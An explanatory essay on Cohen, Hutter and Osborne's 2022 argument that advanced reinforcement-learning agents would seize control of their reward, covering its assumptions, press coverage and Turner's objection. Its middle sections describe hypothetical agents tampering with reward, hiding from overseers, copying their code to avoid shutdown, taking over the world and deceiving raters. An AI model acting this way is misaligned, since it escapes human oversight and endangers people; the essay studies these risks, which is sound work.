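# Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument that advanced AI agents will intervene in their reward

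## The paper, the ideas it uses and how it was received

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) appeared in August 2022 in *AI Magazine*, a peer-reviewed journal of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Cohen, Hutter and Osborne considered a program that has to work out its goal from the rewards people give it. They argued from six assumptions that a sufficiently capable program of this kind, which did not yet exist, would probably seize control of the rewards, and that people would probably not survive. News outlets in Britain, the United States and India soon repeated the conclusion, mostly without the assumptions.

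### Reinforcement learning and wireheading

The paper is mainly about reinforcement learning (RL), a way of building programs that act. Cohen explained RL in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He calls the program an *agent* and its outputs *actions*. The agent receives *observations*, such as camera images, and *reward*, a number that indicates how well it is doing. It learns from its past actions and observations how actions lead to future reward, then selects the actions it predicts will earn the most. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford news item about the paper, compares the agent to a dog working out which tricks lead to treats.

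A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, often a trained neural network. The *horizon* is how far into the future the agent counts reward when it plans. Cohen calls an agent "myopic" if it pursues only the next reward. An agent with a long horizon may give up some reward now, or spend time gathering information, to get more reward later.

The agent starts without knowing how its actions affect reward, and finding out is the hard part. In an article explaining their paper to general readers in The Conversation, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne trace the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a series of patients so as to cure the most. Trying the treatment that looks worse so far teaches the doctor something, but the patient who receives it may miss being cured. The statistician Peter Whittle recalled that the problem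 exhausted so many Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as sabotage.

People often cite AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, as a triumph of RL. Cohen told Hear This Idea that "optimal control" might be a better name for that kind of system, since its designers give it the rules of the game. Nobody can give an agent the rules of the real world, so it has to learn them, including where its reward comes from.

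Designers of RL systems hope that if an agent gets reward only when it does what people want, the actions that earn the most reward will be the ones people want. Wireheading is one way this can fail. The term comes from brain stimulation. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in their brains repeatedly pressed a lever for a pulse of current. Science fiction writers imagined human "wireheads" who stimulated their own brains, and AI researchers adopted the term for an agent that gets its reward by acting on the reward mechanism, without doing what the reward was for. Others call this reward tampering, which Hutter had already studied with Tom Everitt and others. Cohen and colleagues prefer "intervening in the provision of reward".

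The comparison with addiction is helpful up to a point. The University of Oxford likens the agent to a heroin addict, but notes that the drug impairs the addict while nothing impairs the agent. An agent that has gained control of its reward can still plan as well as before, and it has that control to protect, so it can be dangerous in a way that a rat pressing a lever for reward is not.

### The authors and what they concluded

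Michael Cohen, the lead author, was a doctoral student in engineering science at Oxford. He worked with the third author, an Oxford professor of machine learning. The professor signed the paper as Michael A. Osborne and appears as Maike Osborne in Exeter College, Oxford's *Fellow in Engineering Science Professor Maike Osborne speaks*. Marcus Hutter's website, quoted in Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, described him as a senior researcher at Google DeepMind in London and an honorary professor at the Australian National University in Canberra.

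Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that an agent would probably intervene in the provision of its reward if it plans over the long term in a world it has to learn about, could take over that world if it tried, and satisfies six assumptions about how it reasons and what it can do. They argue that it would use all the energy it could get to keep that reward safe for good, leaving people none to grow food.

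### From a Twitter thread to the headlines

On 6 September 2022 Cohen summarised the paper in a thread of fifteen posts on Twitter. He noted that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others had already argued that advanced AI threatens humanity. He wrote that "under the conditions we have identified" an existential catastrophe was "not just possible, but likely", a much stronger conclusion than that of any previous publication.

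Motherboard, Vice's technology site, interviewed Cohen and ran a long article. Slashdot, a technology forum, reposted its headline, *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*. The headline used "will" for an outcome that Cohen had called likely under certain conditions.

The article was more careful than its headline. Cohen explained in it that his argument depends on scarcity. With infinite resources he would be "extremely uncertain about what would happen", but with finite resources there is competition, and people should not expect to win against something that can outwit them at every turn. He also said there was no point in racing to build such a system, because nobody knew how to control it. Much of the rest of the article covered a different complaint, from Khadijah Abdurahman, who directs a programme called We Be Imagining at Columbia University.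 She told Motherboard that fear of a superintelligent AI "seems like a fear of God", and pointed to the algorithms that already sort Black families in the American child welfare system. Her objection is to what people choose to worry about and does not address whether the argument is correct. Cohen partly agreed with its practical conclusion, saying that people should be more suspicious of the artificial agents already in use and did not need his paper to reach that view.

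Other outlets reworked the headline. Tangermann's *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will “Likely” Annihilate Humankind* kept "likely", and The Independent ran *‘Existential catastrophe’ caused by AI is likely unavoidable, DeepMind researcher warns*. BGR's bolder *New Paper By Google And Oxford Scientists Claims AI Will Soon Destroy* (2022) added "soon". When MPs asked Cohen about superhuman AI a few months later, he said he had "no idea when it will come" (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

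### DeepMind's denial

Nearly all of these headlines mentioned Google or DeepMind, and DeepMind objected. A spokesperson told Vice that the company "was not involved in this work" and that the authors had requested corrections. The spokesperson said Hutter had contributed only as a university professor and that the DeepMind affiliation printed in the journal was an "error". The affiliation was still there when Vice wrote its follow-up. The company asked Motherboard to remove its name from the story and declined to say whether it agreed with the paper.

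Cohen asked for a similar correction. Motherboard refused both, citing a policy of correcting a headline only if it contains a factual error.

Vice then compared the affair to the case of Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who co-authored a paper on the ethics of large machine learning models in 2020 while working at Google. According to Vice, Google demanded she remove her name and retract the paper, and ultimately fired her. After Motherboard's first article, Gebru tweeted that she had asked Google whether she could sign the 2020 paper under a different affiliation, and "was met with laughter". Margaret Mitchell, another AI ethicist whom Google had fired, tweeted that the company claimed full say over what its employees published.

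If their accounts are right, Google allowed Hutter an arrangement that it had refused Gebru, and it is reasonable to criticize the company for that. The comparison is much weaker as evidence of suppression. Nothing in Vice's report suggests that DeepMind tried to stop Hutter's paper or punished him for it, and the lead author, a student at Oxford, wanted the same correction. Motherboard's policy also protected the wrong part of the headline. Hutter did work at DeepMind, so the part that the company disliked was accurate, but the part about AI eliminating humanity needed correcting.

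### What the coverage left out and got wrong

The authors' article in The Conversation is a good standard for judging the press coverage, because it was also written for people who would never read the paper. It is no milder than the newspaper reports, so the pessimism did not originate with journalists. The authors write that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

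The press coverage didn't explain the assumptions on which the argument depends. In The Conversation, the claim applies to a powerful RL system that "satisfies a handful of plausible assumptions", and the article describes several of them, for instance that the agent has no strong built-in convictions about minor details of the world, or that it can test its ideas without risking much reward. The six assumptions aren't numbered there either, which probably made them harder to report. Several outlets printed Cohen's words "under the conditions we have identified" without naming a single condition. Felton (2022), in *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"*, retold the paper's main thought experiment better than anyone else, but cut those words from the quotation under the headline. Tangermann ended with the paper's conclusion "if these assumptions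 hold true", but hadn't mentioned any assumptions. BGR said it would name the chief assumption, but instead gave the conclusion that AIs intervening in their rewards would be very bad.

Motherboard came closest, reporting that the authors call almost all their assumptions "contestable or conceivably avoidable", an important concession that most other outlets left out. But the examples it gave were largely its own, so rejecting them would not refute the paper's argument. One was that the AI "might resemble humanity", which the argument does not require. Another was that AI and humanity would compete for resources in a zero-sum game, which the authors present as a conclusion rather than an assumption.

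The worst technical mistake also began at Motherboard, which told readers as background that the most successful AI models were generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One produces pictures, for example, and the other learns to tell them from real ones, so both improve. The confusion presumably arose because the second network's "grading" resembles reward. But the argument does not apply to a GAN that makes pictures, because it does not act in the world, plan ahead or reason about where its grades come from. The claim about success was also out of date, since the prominent image generators of 2022, such as Stable Diffusion, worked by removing noise from an image step by step. Das (2022), in *Google and Oxford scientists claim AI might destroy mankind in future*, added to the mistake by saying that GANs themselves would learn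 to cheat and harm humanity.

Copying also led to some false attributions. Motherboard's reporter concluded that work on more powerful AI should go ahead "slowly—if at all", but The Independent printed the sentence as a quotation from Cohen. Das credited the paper with a comparison between fear of AI and fear of aliens that Motherboard had made.

The paper's abstract is enough to refute the phrase "likely unavoidable". In the paper, Cohen and colleagues list five approaches to avoiding the problem and their concerns about each. In The Conversation, they ask researchers to design agents that break the paper's assumptions, and suggest that governments might ban agents that operate among people and use a great deal of computing power to plan far ahead.

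Cohen and Osborne gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in January 2023. Cohen told the MPs that superhuman AI "could kill everyone", which The Independent reported as a warning of human extinction. He also said that the risks come "only from a specific subclass of algorithms", and that regulation could target those algorithms without affecting most of the economic value of AI.

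### What peer review certifies

Cohen posted an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, on the forum LessWrong and entered it for a prize from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) To persuade busy readers to keep reading, he wrote that the paper was "the only peer-reviewed argument that AI X-risk is likely" and that professional computer scientists had "certified" it as valid.

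The commenters mostly objected to the word "certified" rather than "only". One said that the line had made him less inclined to read on, because peer review is one of the weaker reasons to believe something, and an author who leads with it seems to have nothing better. Cohen answered that reviewers make mistakes but aim to certify validity, and he offered to bet on a survey of academic computer scientists. His critic declined the bet because what academics say about reviewing differs from what they do. He argued that reviewers constantly make mistakes and rarely check code, that journals almost never retract papers, and that a paper rejected by one journal can go to the next. Cohen replied that frequent retractions would also have counted against peer review, and that he was making strong claims only for review at good venues, such as a journal with AAAI's name on it.

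The critic seems right about how reviewers behave, but his point about code hardly applies here. A Slashdot reader who skimmed the paper counted one equation, three lines of pseudocode and no links to supporting code. The paper had no software to check, and a careful reviewer can follow its argument, which is in prose.

Even if the reviewers followed the argument and found every step sound, they could have certified only that catastrophe is likely if the six assumptions hold. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if those premises are false. Cohen gave his own probabilities for the assumptions in the essay, which no journal had reviewed. One commenter complained that the title made it sound as if the estimates had passed peer review, and Cohen thanked him and changed the title.

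## The authors' case, from an ambiguous signal to catastrophe

Cohen gave a short version of the argument on the Center for AI Policy's podcast. Advanced RL agents are likely to be extremely good at maximizing reward, and truly maximizing it means eliminating threats to it, so a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to do that. He warned that this was "not quite careful enough". For one thing, it leaves open what the agent believes its reward depends on. An agent that was sure its reward depended on people's wellbeing would have to protect people to protect its reward. Much of the full argument is about how an agent would come to treat reward as a signal it can seize.

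### The magic box

Cohen and colleagues begin with a thought experiment that assumes away most other difficulties. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that accurately measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

One alternative to the box is to tell the agent in words to make the world better. Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that he had seen no convincing way to turn a sentence into a program that picks actions that fit the sentence's intended meaning, though he didn't call it impossible. A physical signal still plays a part in language models, because developers train them partly with rewards based on human ratings, although Cohen's answer sounds dated now that people instruct these models in plain English.

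Once the agent has collected some rewards, it needs an explanation of where they come from. Cohen describes two. In the *distal model*, reward equals the number the box displays, and in the *proximal model*, it equals the number the camera sees. (Distal means far from the agent's own computation, and proximal means close to it.) Both models fit every past reward perfectly, because the camera has always seen what the box displayed. Both would also fit more rewards of the same kind.

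To tell the models apart, the agent has to make the number the camera records differ from the number on the box. Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the agent holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The camera records the 1, so the agent receives a reward of 1 and drops the distal model. The agent learns only from the rewards it receives, so it would drop the distal model even if a person watching protested that this reward was fake.

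No experiment can support the distal model in the same way. The agent could tamper with the wire behind the camera and show that the camera doesn't matter either, but that would only support a model still closer to its own computation. Cohen and colleagues write in an abstract that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

Perhaps the designers could cover the camera themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen imagined a button for this purpose. The distal model would still fit all the data unchanged, but so would a slightly more complicated proximal model, in which reward is the number the camera sees as long as nobody is pressing the button. That model could predict anything for the moments when someone is pressing it, because those rewards don't count. Cohen thought that enough changes like this might make the proximal model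 so complicated that the agent would never consider it, and he wanted people to research whether that could work.

### From two hypotheses to an experiment

Cohen went through the six assumptions in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the agent's experiment with the paper, and assumptions 5 and 6 lead from there to catastrophe.

Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent comes up with hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do, so its hypotheses would include the proximal model. The paper gives the example of an agent that talks to a depressed patient. A human therapist forms ideas about what causes the depression and what might relieve it, and it is hard to see how an agent could do better than the therapist without being at least as good at forming such ideas. Cohen also uses the example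 of an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another and plays each 50 times. To do well, it must use the first few attempts to work out what earns reward and the rest to earn it. Some researchers reply that a trained agent need not aim at reward.

The agent must also find the question worth investigating. Assumption 2 is that an advanced agent probably understands the benefits and drawbacks of learning and acts rationally on that understanding, so it will run a test when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Cohen argues that an agent can hardly be extremely competent in the world if it chooses badly what to learn. Designers might build in this kind of planning, or training might produce it while searching for policies that earn more reward. He doesn't think it is inevitable, since he has designed a theoretical agent that violates the assumption, but he had to design it that way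 deliberately.

Assumption 3 is that the agent probably has no large inductive bias for the distal model. An inductive bias is a learner's built-in preference for some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. This assumption keeps the agent from dismissing the proximal model before it has any evidence, though the agent may still think the distal model is more likely.

Cohen uses chess as an example of how this can fail. If an agent has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a very simple explanation. The proximal alternative involves a planet, a computer that simulates chess games and a memory cell that records who won. A rational agent would spend no time on something so much more complicated, and would struggle to test it by moving pawns. But an agent that works in the real world has to understand things like computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model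 adds little to what it already has to represent.

Cohen's second reason is that people who dismiss reasonable hypotheses without evidence are dogmatic, which makes them less competent. This reason is weaker, because designers might be able to give an agent one strong prejudice about its reward while leaving it open-minded about everything else. Cohen's own remarks about the button are consistent with that.

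A sceptic could also point out that some very useful programs work only in worlds as small as a chessboard. AlphaTensor, for example, searches an abstract space for faster ways to multiply matrices. Cohen replies that a person first had to notice that this small problem was worth solving. A very advanced agent would be better than people at noticing such problems, so its owners would have little reason to confine it to a single small problem.

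Assumption 4 is that, according to both models, the agent would lose little reward by running the experiment, which leaves it no remaining reason not to run it. The relevant loss is that of the least harmful way to run the experiment, so anyone who says the loss is large is saying that a brilliant agent could not find a way to lose less. Cohen thinks such a claim needs proof in each setting.

Whether the agent runs the experiment depends on how much it expects to lose by doing so, whatever the actual loss would be. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites Leike and Hutter's result that an agent planning rationally from its initial beliefs may never arrive at the best policy, however long it runs, if it believes it would lose too much by exploring. So assumption 2 alone doesn't imply that the agent will run the experiment.

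The argument also requires that the agent can run the experiment, which Cohen later conceded he could have made a separate assumption. He considered an agent that has stopped seeing its rewards, knows this, and tries to maximize the rewards it would have received. Because it can never test which of the two models is right, it would be rational to optimize for both, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and devote vast resources both to protecting it and to raising the number on the box, which means making the world very good. The outcome for people depends heavily on whether the agent can run the test.

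A small calculation shows how assumptions 2, 3 and 4 fit together. It is an illustration, not part of the authors' argument, and at first it ignores the risk that people shut the agent down. Let *p* be the agent's credence in the proximal model, meaning the probability it gives to that model. Let *g* be the extra reward per step from controlling what the camera sees, *h* the number of steps left in the agent's horizon, and *c* the reward that the test costs. Testing pays if

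*p* × *g* × *h* > *c*

Suppose the box usually displays 0.6, so a paper with a 1 on it would add 0.4 reward per step. Suppose also that the agent loses 1 reward by running the test, the most that a single step can bring.

| Credence in the proximal model (*p*) | Steps left (*h*) | Expected gain (*p* × *g* × *h*) | Does the agent test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 40 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.02 | No |
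| One in a billion | 10,000 | 0.000004 | No |

Cohen gave a similar case on the podcast Hear This Idea. If one explanation is a billion times more likely than the other, and only the next five rewards count, the agent shouldn't test. But a long horizon can make up for a low credence. Even at a credence of one in a billion, the test in the table becomes worthwhile once the agent has more than 2.5 billion steps left. So a bias large enough to stop one agent from testing might not stop another that plans further ahead.

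The risk of shutdown changes the calculation considerably, because an agent with a long horizon also has more to lose. In the first row of the table, the agent stands to gain 40 from the test but already expects about 6,000 in ordinary reward (0.6 for each of 10,000 steps). A chance of shutdown above about 0.65% would outweigh the gain. The test is therefore worth running only if people probably won't notice it or won't mind.

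### Taking over and using all the energy

After the experiment, the agent tries to maximize the number its camera records for as far ahead as it plans. It could tape a 1 over the lens, but people would notice and switch it off. Cohen told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that something much smarter than people would presumably avoid "sending any red flags while we still could pull the plug". He said that if he were the agent, he might start by copying his code to a machine nobody knew about. To keep its reward permanently, the agent has to reach a position where nobody can stop it. An interviewer at Hear This Idea suggested tamper-proof wires and a Faraday cage, but Cohen's argument already assumes that the agent would have to take over the world.

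Cohen, Hutter and Osborne use Assumption 5 to argue that this is possible. They assume that an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument could rule out. Cohen adds that if a way to take over exists, a sufficiently advanced agent will probably find it. Assumption 5 is odd as a general principle, because failing to prove that something is impossible is usually poor evidence that it is possible. The interviewer observed that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is hard. The assumption is more convincing as a rule about the burden of proof, under which designers shouldn't rely on an agent having no way to take over unless they can show that it has none.

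Cohen argues that an agent that has already secured its reward would still need a lot of energy, because its reward is never completely safe. Suppose it has a one in a million chance of losing control of the signal in the next million years, and could use more energy to reduce that to one in ten million. A person would probably not bother. But if failure would deprive the agent of reward for the whole million years, the reduction gains it about eleven months of maximal reward on average, and it doesn't count the energy used as a loss. So it uses the energy, then looks for the next improvement, which might be building defences against comets. In The Conversation, Cohen and colleagues also mention cosmic rays and "meddling humans", and conclude that people would have to compete with the agent for "every joule of usable energy on Earth".

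The agent would keep using more energy despite diminishing returns, because even a tiny reduction in risk is better than none. It would stop only if using more energy began to add risk. That could happen, but people would survive only if it happened before the agent took the energy they need to grow food.

The paper treats this competition as a game, and Futurism's *We're Doomed* quotes the line "losing this game would be fatal". Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game if winning is possible. It supports the last step, in which the agent, rather than people, gets the energy. Cohen told MPs that they would not be happy if their lives depended on beating an AI at chess. At the same hearing, Osborne warned against reading too much into AI's success at games, which have explicit rules, plenty of data and usually no hidden information. Cohen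 acknowledged the difference and said that the hard part to accept was that AI could be just as good at "outfoxing us geopolitically".

Chess can't settle that question, but the question matters less under Cohen's later definition. In his essay, he defines a "sufficiently advanced" agent as one that could take over the world if it tried. That makes assumptions 5 and 6 nearly true by definition, so a sceptic should ask whether anyone will ever build such an agent. Cohen more or less accepts this. He writes that assumption 6 amounts to assuming that such an agent is a coherent idea, and he told the Center for AI Policy that the paper makes no claim about which agents people are likely to build.

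People might have other AI systems on their side. Cohen replies that if these are also long-term RL agents, and advanced enough to matter, assumptions 1 to 4 apply to them too. The strongest agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them forever if they stayed out of its way, and people could not match that offer. Setting two equally capable agents against each other doesn't reassure him either. He compares it to two people shooting basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides, hoping the balls will collide every time. His reply depends on the helpers being the same kind of agent, and he is much more comfortable with AI systems that imitate people.

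### Editing its own code

The interviewers at Hear This Idea also objected that an agent clever enough to defend itself against comets should be clever enough to change its own code and give itself maximal reward. That seems much easier than taking over the world, so one would expect the agent to do it first, and it sounds harmless.

Cohen first answered that the agent judges every action by its model of reward. If it believes that reward depends on what the camera sees, changing its code doesn't help, because the camera still sees the same number. The interviewer then suggested an even more proximal model, in which reward depends on the value in one of the computer's memory cells. Cohen agreed that such an agent might set the cell to its maximum. But it would also predict that people would notice and shut it down, perhaps the next day, which would be a poor result for an agent that plans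 over the long term. It would therefore have to protect the memory cell as well, which would again lead it to take over the world.

They tried two variations. In one, the agent erases its memory of the times it missed out on reward. Cohen said he didn't think any model of the world consistent with the past data would make that a way to get more reward. In the other, the agent edits itself to believe the distal model, which its designers hoped it would believe. But an agent that discarded a hypothesis without evidence might be discarding the correct one, and would lose reward as a result, so it has no reason to do this.

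The reply works for an agent that plans well. A less capable one might change its memory cell and get switched off, and Cohen doesn't deny it. He says an agent's behavior isn't strategically important until its actions have recognizable effects. That seems right about the danger, since one agent disabling itself doesn't prevent someone from building a better planner.

### A perfectly specified reward

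People often explain AI failures by saying that the designers rewarded the wrong thing. Osborne gave the MPs an example from Paris in 1908, where a dog received a piece of steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. Soon it was rescuing children every other day, and it turned out to be pushing them in. Better rules for handing out steak might have prevented this. At the same hearing, Cohen described a dog that finds the cupboard where its owner keeps the treats. The dog can then help itself, however carefully the owner decides when it deserves a treat. Cohen added that a bear would probably take the whole bag from its trainer.

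*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes the same distinction in general terms. Designers need to specify the reward better when an agent exploits a badly chosen measure of success, but when it interferes with the measurement itself, they need a system in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

The magic box is always right about how good the world is, which rules out the first kind of failure, but the agent still ends up covering the camera. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", which people use for cases like an agent in a boat-racing game that collects bonus items and ignores the race. The term suggests that designers could avoid the problem by thinking harder about what to reward. In his view, any reward must reach the agent through a physical process, and a sufficiently advanced agent can interfere with that process.

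Cohen argues that other kinds of information about the goal have the same weakness as reward. Suppose an agent gets no reward and has to infer its goal by watching what people do. It might conclude that people act to make good things happen, or that they act to get human-like actions recorded on its machine. If it adopted the second idea, it would take control of the machine and keep such recordings coming. Cohen grants that an agent might find the second idea less plausible than the proximal model of reward.

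One interviewer asked whether the argument needed the ambiguity, since even an agent with the right goal might seize power to avoid being interrupted. Cohen agreed that it might, but said that an agent sure of the distal model would use that power to raise the number on the magic box, which would mean making the world better. If the agent's reward came from a person typing in how satisfied they were, and the agent believed that the person's real satisfaction was what counted, it might not take over at all, because the person might be dissatisfied with a takeover.

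## The objection that trained agents need not aim at reward

The argument so far assumes that the agent tries to maximize reward and only has to learn where reward comes from. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, challenged this assumption a month before the paper appeared. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), he argues that reward shapes an agent during training without becoming what the agent wants. If he is right, a trained agent could know how to seize its reward and not want to.

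Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over its task when it can have only one. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza and take the reward. An agent that earns a lot of reward isn't necessarily a reward optimizer, since an agent that cares only about its task may earn just as much.

### What reward does in training

The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to how its actions turned out. In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting it to the "model-free" kind, in which the algorithm doesn't use a model of the world to predict the results of actions. One of the simplest is REINFORCE, which the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. It changes the weights of the policy's neural network roughly like this:

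change in weights = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × direction that makes the chosen action more likely

The baseline is usually an average of past rewards. The network becomes more likely to choose an action in similar situations if the action earns more than the baseline, and less likely if it earns less. Reward sets the size and sign of the change. The network need not receive the reward as an input, and the formula doesn't make it represent reward or want it.

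Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts trash in a can. The AI is presumably computing things about trash and cans at those moments, so the training updates strengthen those computations. Suppose the AI later works out what the button does. Pressing it would train the AI to press buttons, and it would put less trash away in future. An AI that has come to care about putting trash away therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

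Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected people for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success at spreading their genes), but people don't set out to maximize that. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it in training. If an agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors seeking red objects just as strongly as seeking reward.

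Theorems show that certain RL algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner thinks these theorems don't apply to agents in the real world, because an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. Cocaine may be very rewarding, but a person who has never taken it isn't compelled to cross the world for it.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Cohen's co-author Hutter devised, maximizes reward by construction. Turner agrees that it would kill people and wirehead forever, but he doesn't expect training to produce anything like it.

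Sam Ringer, in *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (2022), put the same idea more simply. If a model were conscious, training would feel like waking up in an environment with no memories, acting for a while, passing out, and waking up slightly altered. It would never see a reward. Ringer compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do, which eventually produces a dog that sits on command without any dog ever having been given a biscuit.

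Ringer's best example is CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran to the right anyway. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward, so training could not favor the first. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent remains capable but pursues a goal that happened to coincide with the intended one during training.

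Ringer goes too far in treating it as obvious that a model that never sees reward won't learn the goal "get more reward." A model can learn about things it never sees, and a commenter pointed out that developers can give it the reward as an input. The objection also offers little comfort to people worried about Cohen's conclusion, because Ringer accepts that training could produce a model whose internal goal closely tracks its overseer's ratings, and that such a model might deceive the overseer to get better ratings.

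Turner later named Cohen's paper as an example of the mistake he had in mind. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had given a talk at an alignment workshop in which one slide presented RL agents as reward maximizers and the next cited the paper. Turner challenged him and was unsure afterward whether Bengio had backed down. Turner described the paper as a strong version of the claim that policies will maximize reward because that is the point of RL. This description is unfair because the paper lists its assumptions, but Cohen does rely heavily on the idea that nobody gets extremely good at something without trying.

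### How well Cohen's replies work

Cohen discussed Turner's essay in his own, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and said he couldn't find an argument in it. His main reply uses the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. The agent has to treat the score as evidence about its goal and then do whatever raises it. Objectors on Twitter said the agent could start with a guess about what success means and revise it, as people do. Cohen answered that if reward measures success, this describes deliberately optimizing reward. He argued that an agent that had learned to do this in new games would then consider the same strategy elsewhere and find that it worked there too.

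The first half of this is convincing, because some tasks do require a policy that reads feedback and acts on it. Turner partly allows for this in his essay, writing that training on many kinds of task may keep reinforcing thoughts about reward, while thoughts about mazes or sonnets each help with only one kind. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a similar reason why training might favor a single goal that applies everywhere.

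The second half of the argument is weaker, because an agent can track reward without wanting to tamper with it. Someone trying to win an unfamiliar game watches the score, but editing the number would defeat their purpose. Cohen said on the podcast Hear This Idea that the agent doesn't have to care about reward as such. A chatbot might learn to seek messages like "perfect, that's great", and it could interfere with those messages instead. But this still assumes that the chatbot wants the message itself rather than a satisfied user.

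Cohen also thinks the dispute is partly about wording. If he says an agent believes reward comes from winning at chess, and someone else says the agent just wants to win at chess, he thinks both are describing the same agent. In his terms, the agent holds the distal model, with an inductive bias strong enough to rule out the alternatives. He prefers his wording because it makes clear how strong that bias has to be.

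The translation fails for Turner's trash-collecting AI, which knows that pressing the button delivers reward. To fit Cohen's description, it would have to believe, falsely, that reward comes only from putting trash away. Cohen argues that agents with such stubborn beliefs will be less competent, but Turner's AI has no false beliefs and wants something other than reward. The two descriptions agree only until the agent learns how its reward works, and Cohen's argument is about what happens after that.

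Cohen's account of goal misgeneralization has the same weakness. He regards the CoinRun result as a failure of competence: a good agent would try the goal it found most plausible, then try another if no reward came. That is a failure only if the agent was pursuing reward. An agent whose goal was to go right, and which did so, succeeded. Cohen acknowledged that in some of these experiments the agent may no longer see its reward and so can't correct itself, and he expected such agents to be of limited use. Language models have since become very useful while running with fixed weights and no reward signal.

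His argument about evolution is stronger. He says people are fairly good at spreading their genes and would be better at it if evolution weren't such a slow and clumsy optimizer. RL algorithms will discard less rewarding policies much faster, and they can also train on simulated situations. Evolution hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, but an algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate sperm banks and adjust the policy in advance. This is a good reason to expect trained agents to pursue fewer crude substitutes for reward than people pursue for genetic fitness. But for training to produce an agent that seizes its reward, the algorithm would have to simulate such seizures and score them highly.

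Turner's other human example is that people seem to learn their values through something like reinforcement learning, yet most don't wirehead. Cohen replies that people aren't pure reinforcement learners. He says they feel attracted to others before anyone has touched them romantically, so past rewards can't explain the attraction. Turner and his collaborators had argued that the genome could hardly locate a concept like death inside a brain that hasn't learned it yet. Cohen answers that, however hard that seems, the genome evidently does locate the concept of the opposite sex.

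Cohen is right that this weakens the human evidence. Turner's own view of people is less reassuring than his conclusion. He thinks most would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, though he doubts that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's reward signal. But the argument from the update formula doesn't depend on people. Cohen's explanation might also apply to language models, which learn much of their behavior by imitating human text before RL starts. If goals from another source stop people from pursuing reinforcement at all costs, they might stop a model too.

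### Agents that plan

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher and essayist, objected that Turner's argument covers only agents trained with model-free policy gradients, and that these aren't the ones to worry about. He argued that an agent that plans with a model of the world will optimize reward if it is clever enough. He counts language models among such agents because they learn to imitate people who plan.

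He also argued that the claim is wrong even if it is limited to model-free training. Suppose a program chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A simple network without memory learns to pull left. If someone then stops the training and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left forever. Suppose instead that someone trains a network with memory in the same way, but swaps the levers from time to time and shows it the rewards it has received. Even with its weights frozen, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after a swap, then changes to the one that gives reward. Model-free training has therefore produced a policy that responds to reward without further training.

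This refutes the idea that policy gradients can't produce reward-tracking policies, and it supports Cohen's point about video games. It doesn't produce a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because pulling the rewarded lever is both the task and the only way to get reward, so the two never conflict.

The two also disagreed about AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. Branwen says it optimizes reward, because its search through future moves corrects its learned estimates and leads it to give up pieces or territory when that makes a win more certain. Turner says that combining a learned estimate with search doesn't amount to caring about the reward signal. Their disagreement matters little for Cohen's argument, because AlphaZero searches only through moves in the game, none of which tampers with the computer.

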